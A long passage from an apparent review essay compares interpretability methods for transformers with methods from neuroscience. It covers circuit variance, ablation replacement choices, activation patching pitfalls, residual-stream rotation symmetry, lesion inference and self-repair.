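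The wording of the prompts matters even more. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb sentences in GPT-2 small. They compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second model.

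Some variation between circuits is noise, because drawing a new sample of prompts from the same dataset can change the result. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with a better way of scoring edges. But noise can't explain the two groups, because it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. They conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in unlimited ways. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers didn't solve the problem, because they also used different circuits for different templates.

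Perhaps "subject–verb agreement" is a useful category for linguists but doesn't match any single procedure in the model. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. That would be practical, but each task would then have one circuit by definition. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it avoids averaging over templates, but it doesn't show whether another prompt would use the same path.

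The way edges are removed can also change which ones count as part of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses a particular edge only for token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that edge's signal with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so this test excludes the edge from the circuit, but replacing the signal with zeros destroys the position information, which makes the edge essential. The right answer depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

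Neuroscientists also use "circuit" for the part of a wiring diagram that is active during a behaviour, and what they include depends on the task and on a threshold. But they choose from connections that anatomy has already narrowed down. In a transformer, a claim that one component doesn't influence another is always a claim about the size of an effect on certain prompts.

### Narrow channels between heads

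A link between two attention heads in GPT-2 small could carry up to 64 independent signals, because each head reads and writes through 64 dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that some important links use only one or two. They studied the Mary and John task, for which earlier researchers had traced a circuit. In that circuit, "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 make a "mover" head in layer 9 attend less to the repeated name, so the mover head copies the other name.

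When Merullo and colleagues calculated $C$ for whole heads, pairs that they knew to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. So they split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each inhibition head then had one piece that matched the mover head far better than its other pieces did. One match was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting that best-matching piece from the weights usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although it had little effect for one of the four heads.

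They also replaced an inhibition head's output with different multiples of the direction its piece writes. Some multiples made the mover head avoid the first name and others made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries the position of a name in the sentence, not the name itself.

Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, followed by the same list in a different order with one object missing, and asked it for the missing one. Changing one head's signal could direct the mover head to the first or last object but not to each of those in between. When they varied the signals from three heads together, the three-dimensional space of signals divided into regions, one for each position in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may be why the model does badly on long lists. Setting the signals to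 the region for the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%.

This is a circuit explanation because it identifies particular heads and the links between them. But it also explains the errors on long lists by the shape of a space, as a population explanation would. It needs the heads to show where the signal comes from and the space to show why ten objects are harder than three.

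Merullo and colleagues studied two small models, starting from a circuit others had found. They didn't find a comparable narrow channel for links into keys. But Wang ranked whole heads and found that one head in layer 4 had the strongest key link to every induction head in GPT-2 small. Key links may use more dimensions.

### Rotating the residual stream

A linear step gives the same result on a rotated vector if its weights rotate to match, and the same holds for the whole residual stream. Suppose a rotation $R$ turns every component's output weights into $R W_O$ and its input weights into $W_I R^{\top}$. The components include the embedding, which writes to the stream, and the unembedding, which reads from it. Then $(W_I R^{\top})(R W_O) = W_I W_O$, so every virtual weight stays the same. In the two-coordinate example, a quarter turn changes the writer's direction from (2, 1) to (−1, 2)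 and its contribution to the stream from (6, 3) to (−3, 6). The readers' weights turn as well, so they still receive 15, 3 and 0, and the model's output stays the same. The same rotation has to apply at every layer because all the layers share one stream.

One step could spoil this. Before each attention layer and MLP, a transformer normalises the stream, and whether the symmetry holds depends on how. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

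$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d \sum_i x_i^2}} .$$

RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, but *QuaRot* (2024) explains that the symmetry is exact once those numbers have been moved into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. This breaks the symmetry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can rewrite the model as an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

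Single units of the residual stream therefore have no special meaning. If unit 300 tracked the sentiment of a text, one could build a model with identical behaviour that spread the same information over all the units. The hidden units of an MLP differ because each goes through a nonlinear function separately, so rotating them would change what the model computes. Researchers call this having a privileged basis, which the residual stream lacks.

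Biological neurons resemble the hidden units in this respect, since each has its own firing threshold. Rotating the axes of neural space changes how a neuroscientist describes the activity, but the neurons remain separate parts of the brain. The residual stream has no such parts, so researchers have to describe its contents by directions and subspaces. They would have to do this even if population explanations had failed completely in neuroscience. This doesn't rule out circuits, because the heads and MLP neurons that use the stream are identifiable parts.

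### Outliers that training produces

The symmetry applies to what a model computes, but training doesn't affect all coordinates equally. In large models, some units of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any value in the other units. If training favored no particular direction, a strong feature would almost always be spread over all the units, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each.

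*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests whether features align with the stream's coordinates, using a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. It measures kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and should be 3 if features point in random directions. In the trained model, kurtosis was far higher. Applying a random rotation to the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3, which showed that the extreme values were aligned with the coordinates.

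They then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove the outliers. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which confirmed that the model doesn't need its original coordinates. In the most informative experiment, they built fixed random rotations into a model before training, so that its layers computed in one set of coordinates and passed information through the residual stream in another. The model learned just as well, and extreme values appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed but not in the stream.

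They think the most likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special, but they don't claim to have proved it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who finds a striking unit in the residual stream may be looking at a side effect of training. Outliers still matter in practice because a few of them can dominate the result of any method that compares vectors coordinate by coordinate.

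### Signals outside synapses

Two neurons can signal directly without a synapse between them, because neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Wiring diagrams leave this signaling out, and they often don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals between neurons directly. In 113 immobilised worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording neural activity in the rest of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, were functionally connected, meaning activity in one neuron reliably produced a response in the other.

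These measurements fitted the wiring poorly. Directly wired pairs were more likely than others to be functionally connected, but a large share of them showed no functional connection. A simulation based on the wiring diagram poorly predicted the sizes of the responses. Adjusting the strengths and signs of its connections to fit the data improved the predictions, but they were still poor.

To find out how much signals outside synapses contribute, Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that can't normally release many of the substances that carry these signals. They found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. Those responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

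A functional connection in this study can involve any number of intermediate neurons, so it isn't necessarily a direct link. The genetically modified worms were also less active than normal ones, and chemicals that spread by diffusion may work much better in an animal a millimetre long than in a large brain. Still, one of the worm's two kinds of communication resembles the residual stream, because a neuron releases a signal into a shared medium and each receiver's own properties determine whether it responds. The anatomical standard for a circuit is therefore incomplete even in the animal whose wiring is best known.

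A transformer has no such second route, so its weights contain every link between its components.

### Communication subspaces in the brain

Neuroscientists have found narrow channels between brain areas that resemble those between attention heads. In 2019 João Semedo and colleagues recorded simultaneously from populations of neurons in two visual areas of macaques, V1 and V2, and asked which patterns of activity in V1 predicted activity in V2. Suppose a V2 neuron responds to the sum of two V1 neurons. If one rises by 5 spikes per second and the other falls by 5, activity in V1 changes but the V2 neuron's input does not. Such patterns stay within V1, just as a write in the direction (2, 1) has no effect on a reader with the weights (1, −2). The patterns that do affect V2 form what Semedo and colleagues call a communication subspace.

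The standard way to find a communication subspace, according to *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), is to predict the activity $Y$ of one brain area from the activity $X$ of another as $Y \approx XB$, where the matrix $B$ can pass on only $m$ independent patterns. Researchers increase $m$ until the predictions stop improving. Semedo and colleagues needed fewer dimensions (a smaller $m$) to predict V2 from V1 than to predict one part of V1 from another. The V1 patterns that predicted V2 activity were also not the largest fluctuations within V1. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces the difference in dimensions in a mathematical model of the two areas.

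This is a population explanation, and neuroscientists reached it without seeing the synapses between the neurons they recorded. The channels in GPT-2 suggest that such an explanation does more than make up for missing data, because Merullo and colleagues found the channels in the model's weights and tested them by editing those weights. The evidence from brains is weaker in this respect, because a regression finds correlations, which could also arise if a third area sent the same signal to both V1 and V2.

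Experiments that switch off a brain area provide better evidence of influence. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but the neurons it affected changed within about 100 milliseconds. The higher area's influence on V1 shifted even faster when the picture shown to the mouse predicted a reward. In a transformer, the directions that each head reads and writes stay fixed after training, and only the attention pattern and the signal change from text to text. Researchers can therefore map a transformer's possible channels once, whereas a map of the channels between two cortical areas may apply only to one context and one moment.

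## Lesions in animals, ablations in models, and what each can prove

Silencing one brain area to see what happens in another is a modern form of one of neuroscience's oldest methods, the study of damaged brains. In a famous twentieth-century case, a patient had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses the case to illustrate the usual inference that if damaging a region impairs an ability, the region plays a crucial role in that ability. Interpretability researchers make the same inference when they ablate an attention head and the model starts to fail at a task.

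### Single and double dissociations

Damage that impairs one ability might have impaired all of them, so researchers test whether a region is specialised by comparing abilities. In a single dissociation, damage to region *a* impairs ability A but not ability B. This could happen without specialisation if A is harder than B, since mild general damage would affect the harder ability first. In a double dissociation, damage to region *a* impairs A but not B, and damage to another region *b* impairs B but not A. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, so researchers usually conclude that A depends on *a* and B on *b*.

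*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) explains why even a double dissociation can mislead. One of its examples is the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side of an animal's brain impairs its vision, but further damage to the opposite superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can partly restore it.

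A simple model shows how a second injury can restore a behavior that the first one removed. Suppose an animal turns towards the side with the stronger signal, and each half of the brain supplies a signal of 10. Damage that lowers one signal to 5 makes the animal always turn the same way. Lowering the other signal to 5 restores the balance. A researcher who saw only the first injury would have concluded that turning to the neglected side depends on the damaged tissue, but the animal can turn that way without it.

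In *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (1999), Young, Hilgetag and Scannell reproduced effects of this kind in models of how animals orient themselves. They then simulated damage to the network connecting the thalamus and the cortex, and calculated how activity fell elsewhere. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), they report that every conventional inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. They did recover the functions of the parts in a simple network, using a more formal method that requires knowing the connections. Researchers know a transformer's connections, but Young and colleagues consider such knowledge necessary but not sufficient.

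*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that they mainly helped divide abilities into components, not locate those components. Double dissociations are better suited to dividing abilities than to locating their components. But researchers who ablate attention heads usually want to know where a model does something, and Young and colleagues found that kind of inference unreliable.

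### A skill that survives damage but not silencing

The effect of losing a region can also depend on how suddenly it happens. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that have learned this skill can still perform it after permanent damage to their motor cortex. But the rats did badly when the team used a drug to silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex. One rat that went through both procedures failed under the drug but performed normally ten days after the permanent damage.

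Otchy and colleagues found the reason in zebra finches, whose brain circuits for song are better known. A region called Nif excites another, HVC, which generates the timing of the song. After the team destroyed Nif, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were close to normal. When the team silenced Nif with a drug instead, the birds sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. The same dose given slightly above Nif had no effect, so the drug had not leaked into HVC.

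The team then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed immediately and recovered over several hours. The song and the matching pattern of activity in HVC returned to normal within days, without the birds needing to practice. In a simulation, neurons in HVC that had lost their usual input often failed to reach their firing threshold, and the song broke off until they adjusted. As the simulation predicted, the birds' songs broke off more often at first, though other mechanisms could have contributed.

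Nif was therefore "permissive" for the song, in Otchy and colleagues' terms, because HVC needed Nif's input to work but did not get the song from it. An "instructive" region would supply information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing Nif could not, on its own, show which of these roles it played.

Ablating part of a transformer is more like silencing Nif than destroying it. Later layers receive an input they may never have received in training. Some compensate within the same forward pass, but their weights do not adjust over the following days. Unlike Otchy and colleagues, researchers who study transformers can choose what later layers receive in place of the ablated part's output. This is like silencing Nif while still supplying HVC with its usual level of excitation.

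### What to put in a component's place

The value that replaces a component's output determines what an ablation measures. Suppose a component's output $a$ is 6 for half of all texts and 12 for the other half, and a later part of the model computes $|a - 8|$, as two ReLU neurons can do. Without ablation, the result is 2 or 4. The common ablation methods give the following errors.

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers | Result | Average squared error |
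|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? | 8 | 26 |
| Mean ablation | The average, 9 | What happens if its output stops depending on the text? | 1 | 5 |
| Resample ablation | Its output for a random text, 6 or 12 | What happens if it carries information about the wrong text? | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that causes the least error, 5 or 11 | How well can the rest of the model do without its information? | 3 | 1 |

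All four methods remove the component's information about the current text. Losing that information adds only 1 point of error, because the best guess without it is 3. The other 25 points of error under zero ablation come from inserting a 0, which the later part doesn't normally receive. Even the average can be unnatural, since no text makes this component output 9.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of a component's information "deletion" and the effect of the value inserted in its place "spoofing". To minimize spoofing, it introduces optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. No method that ignores the current text can do less damage, because the average damage from a random replacement can't be lower than the damage from the best single value.

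"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares the methods in GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage researchers measure with the older methods therefore comes from spoofing, which means giving the model misleading values, rather than from removing information. Resampling did more damage than the mean here, unlike in the example above, so neither method always does less damage.

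Zero ablation is particularly disruptive in transformers because every later component reads from the shared residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving a model's performance required keeping more components when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

### Activation patching in both directions

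Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a run on another prompt, usually one that differs in a single respect. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Colosseum is in" and insert a component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carried information about the landmark.

Patching can't detect what the two prompts have in common. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied the name. The paper therefore relied on mean ablation, which gave more complete circuits but made it harder to get good scores.

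Researchers can patch activations in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the original prompt, which tests whether the model needs that component when everything else is intact. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt, which tests whether that component is enough to restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the example of a component C that depends on A and B to show why the two results can differ.

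| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C fails | No change, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs only one of them | No change, because B still works | C recovers |

Noising therefore finds both parts when C needs both, and denoising finds both when either is enough. An automated search that uses only one of these methods can miss half or all of a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a denoising search that tests A first, discards it because nothing changes, and then finds only B.

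### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a model succeeds if at least one of two components is working. Removing either one has no effect because the other is still there. Ablating them one at a time therefore makes both look unimportant, although the model fails when both are removed.

Zavaglia and colleagues deal with this problem in stroke patients using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the $n$ parts one at a time, in every possible order $R$, and averages how much part $i$ improves performance when it joins the set $S_i(R)$ of parts already present:

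$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \Big[v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $v$ is the performance with only the given parts intact. In the example, performance is 0 with neither component and 1 with either or both. If A comes first, it raises performance from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B gets the credit. Each component therefore has a Shapley value of ½.

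The Shapley value alone doesn't show how the parts work together. If the model needs both components, whichever is added second gets all the credit, so each again averages ½. The two cases differ in their interaction, $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$, which is −1 when either component is enough and +1 when both are necessary. A researcher has to test all four combinations to calculate it.

The number of combinations doubles with each part added. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 patterns of damage, but they had only 148 patients and had to predict the missing results with a statistical model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Researchers can test any one of these but not all of them, so they have to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which heads can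 be removed.

Single ablations also miss real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by single ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the value used to replace the ablated head's output. A ranking that took other ablations into account scored at least 0.94.

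### The problems that disappear in models

Many old objections to lesion studies concern practical limits. *Structure–function relationships across scales* lists several: the edges of an injury are often unclear, the injury may cover more than one functional region, the brain may reorganise afterwards, and doctors rarely know how well the patient functioned before the injury. Researchers also can't rule out an earlier, unnoticed illness.

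Ablations in a language model have none of these problems. An experimenter can remove exactly one head, run the intact model on the same prompts for comparison, repeat this on thousands of prompts and then restore the head. The remaining weights don't change unless someone trains the model, and there is no noise from trial to trial.

The problems of interpretation remain. Later parts receive abnormal inputs, parts interact, and showing that a component is needed doesn't show what it does. More precise equipment doesn't solve these problems. Young and colleagues' simulated lesions were exact too, and the conventional inferences still failed.

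### Results that depend on the replacement

Sometimes the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing certain attention heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value specific to the prompt. Random disruption would probably not produce correct ordinary sums, so this is good evidence that the heads added the extra one.

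Other findings are more fragile. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from corrupted prompts. With average activations instead, circuits for a task about documenting code fell to zero accuracy in two models, while a circuit for the same task in a third model kept an accuracy of 0.92. So a claim about the size of such a circuit holds only for the type of replacement used to find it.

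The replacement can even make circuits appear specialised. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from one range of inputs worked slightly better on that range than on others. This advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. However, zero ablation left the circuits in the larger models with almost no accuracy, so there was little room for a difference.

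Some researchers prefer to replace activations with ones from another real input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports their argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from the states it can reach. But an activation from one text can still conflict with what the model has computed about another.

### From "needed" to "does this"

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) in effect applied the logic of dissociation to circuits. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. Then they compared how much performance on each task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed another task's circuit.

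When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Yet for most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing random components of the same number and type. A researcher who had made only the comparison with random components would have concluded that the circuit was important for its task, without noticing that it was about equally important for the others.

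Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but their neurons varied from one example of a task to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For whole components, the figure was 78% to 89%. The researchers tested circuits of sparse autoencoder features in only one model, where they behaved much like neuron circuits. The main results also held under mean ablation.

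The circuits found depended surprisingly heavily on the method used to find them. For whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may do work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, and one of the three attention heads attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. These components may be permissive for the tasks, as Nif is for birdsong. Addition was an exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but by 25% on the other tasks.

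Two other projects borrow more directly from the study of patients. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaging MLPs led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damaging attention produced different symptoms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) isolated circuits for separate language functions but found that the resulting impairments were highly entangled. Different symptoms can therefore reveal broad divisions of labour without showing that each function has its own part of the model.

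A deficit alone doesn't show that a component represents something. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner give three conditions for representation: the activation must carry information about what it represents, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent it. Ablation mainly addresses the second condition, and only in part. Patching provides stronger evidence because researchers can use it to predict a particular wrong answer, such as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", whereas with ablation they can predict only that performance will fall.

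### Patches that work by an unused route

Even a patch that produces the predicted answer can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 .$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

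Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the value for $x = 5$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit gives the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. It activates the second unit instead, because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the patch direction includes both units.

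This can happen in many ways in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP so that patching it would reverse the model's choice between Mary and John, and trained another in the residual stream. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. At 100% no preference is left, and above that the preference has shifted to the wrong name.

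| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no influence of its own. They conclude that the patch created a signal the MLP doesn't normally produce. But the direction in the residual stream passed their further tests, so they don't reject patching along directions in general.

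Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They take the third unit's direction in the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one, and remove the part that cannot affect the output. Patching along the rest raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test would reject this direction too.

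However, this result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than before. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the experiments on GPT-2, the output is 5 again. The same is true for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network can affect a single output. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that its labels are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the misleading direction and the right one.

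The reply's criticism of the measurements is stronger. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the model's preference for that name without changing its answer. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that changes only about 4% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components that each had an effect of this size could together change the answer.

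Both teams found the names' positions in the residual stream after the same layer, and both think the MLP contributes little. Wu and colleagues also found that patching any single head in that layer wasn't enough to change the model's answers, and that patching the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20% of them. So even in one of the best-studied circuits, the heads jointly carry a signal that patching one head doesn't reveal.

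### Activations that no text produces

Patching some coordinates and leaving the rest can create unnatural states, just as interventions on directions can. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both points lie on the edge of the disc, but the combination (1, 1) is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. The same problem arises for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

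They also measured three kinds of real intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching along trained directions. They found that all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, and they note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

Moving activations outside their natural range doesn't undermine a claim about a model's output if the change doesn't affect later layers. The risk is that the change activates units that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues describe a small network with three ReLU units, in which any positive total means class A. For two natural examples of class A, either the first or the second unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B changes the output to A, as intended, but in one of the two cases only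 the third unit is active, which is silent for every natural example.

Such a patch can also have effects that don't show up immediately. An extended version of the network still classifies the patched example as A in some contexts, but in others it outputs a third class, C, which no natural example would produce there. Nobody can test a patch in every context, so agreement on the prompts in one experiment doesn't rule out such effects.

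As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train a direction for patching, which keeps the patched state close to the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the patches' success rate. In artificial data, directions trained this way also worked better on new classes. The penalty lowers the risk of activating silent units but doesn't remove it, and the researchers have no general way to tell which unnatural states are harmful.

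### Whether exact interventions favour circuits

In animals, circuit explanations are easier to test by intervention than population explanations. To silence Nif, an experimenter only has to know where it is. To move a population's activity along a chosen direction, the experimenter would have to control many neurons at once, raising the activity of some and lowering that of others by exact amounts. In a transformer, adding a vector to the residual stream is as easy and as exact as removing a head. Population explanations therefore gain more from exact interventions than circuit explanations do, at least compared with neuroscience.

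Circuits still have one advantage over directions, because a model has a fixed list of heads and neurons, and a researcher can test every one in the same way. There are infinitely many directions, and researchers often find one by training it to have the effect that they then report. A successful patch along such a direction is weaker evidence than an equally large effect from a component that wasn't selected this way. The evidence is stronger if the direction also works on new prompts and if patching the whole component has a similar effect.

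But whole components can be too coarse, as Li and Subramani found. Even when ablating a single head, a researcher has to know which combinations of activations the model normally produces to judge whether the replacement for the head's output is reasonable. Testing a circuit explanation therefore also depends on population activity, specifically the shape of the model's state space.

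## Self-repair in transformers and degeneracy in nervous systems

Even with a well-chosen replacement, an ablation can understate how much a component contributes. Researchers sometimes remove an attention head that strongly supports the right answer and find that the answer hardly changes, because components in later layers change their contributions in the same forward pass, an effect called self-repair. Brains also recover from damage, and some researchers treat this resemblance as a reason to explain transformers the way neuroscientists explain brains. The strength of that reason depends on whether transformers and brains recover in similar ways.

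### Measuring self-repair

A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct token, which is easy to calculate. The head can also affect the score indirectly, through later components that read its output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined self-repair by comparing the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

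where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after an ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablation reduces it to zero. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If no later component responded, the score would fall by the full 0.5 and self-repair would be zero.

They measured this in several families of models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, ablating each head by replacing its output with its output for unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, self-repair occurred on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the correct answer's score even rose after the ablation. For one head with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect on a token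 barely predicted how much the ablation would change the score.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in 2022, when they traced GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, eight others did more of the copying, so the researchers called them "backup name movers". They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

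In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout is not a necessary cause. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time. In one example, removing the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the score of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

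Rushing and Nanda then found that the final normalisation step causes some self-repair by itself. This step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

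Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale produces 0.19 of self-repair. Across many layers, they estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this estimate as rough because a few extreme values can dominate such averages.

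Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP. These neurons partly cancel an attention head's contribution, and they cancel less of it when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the most important neurons differed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

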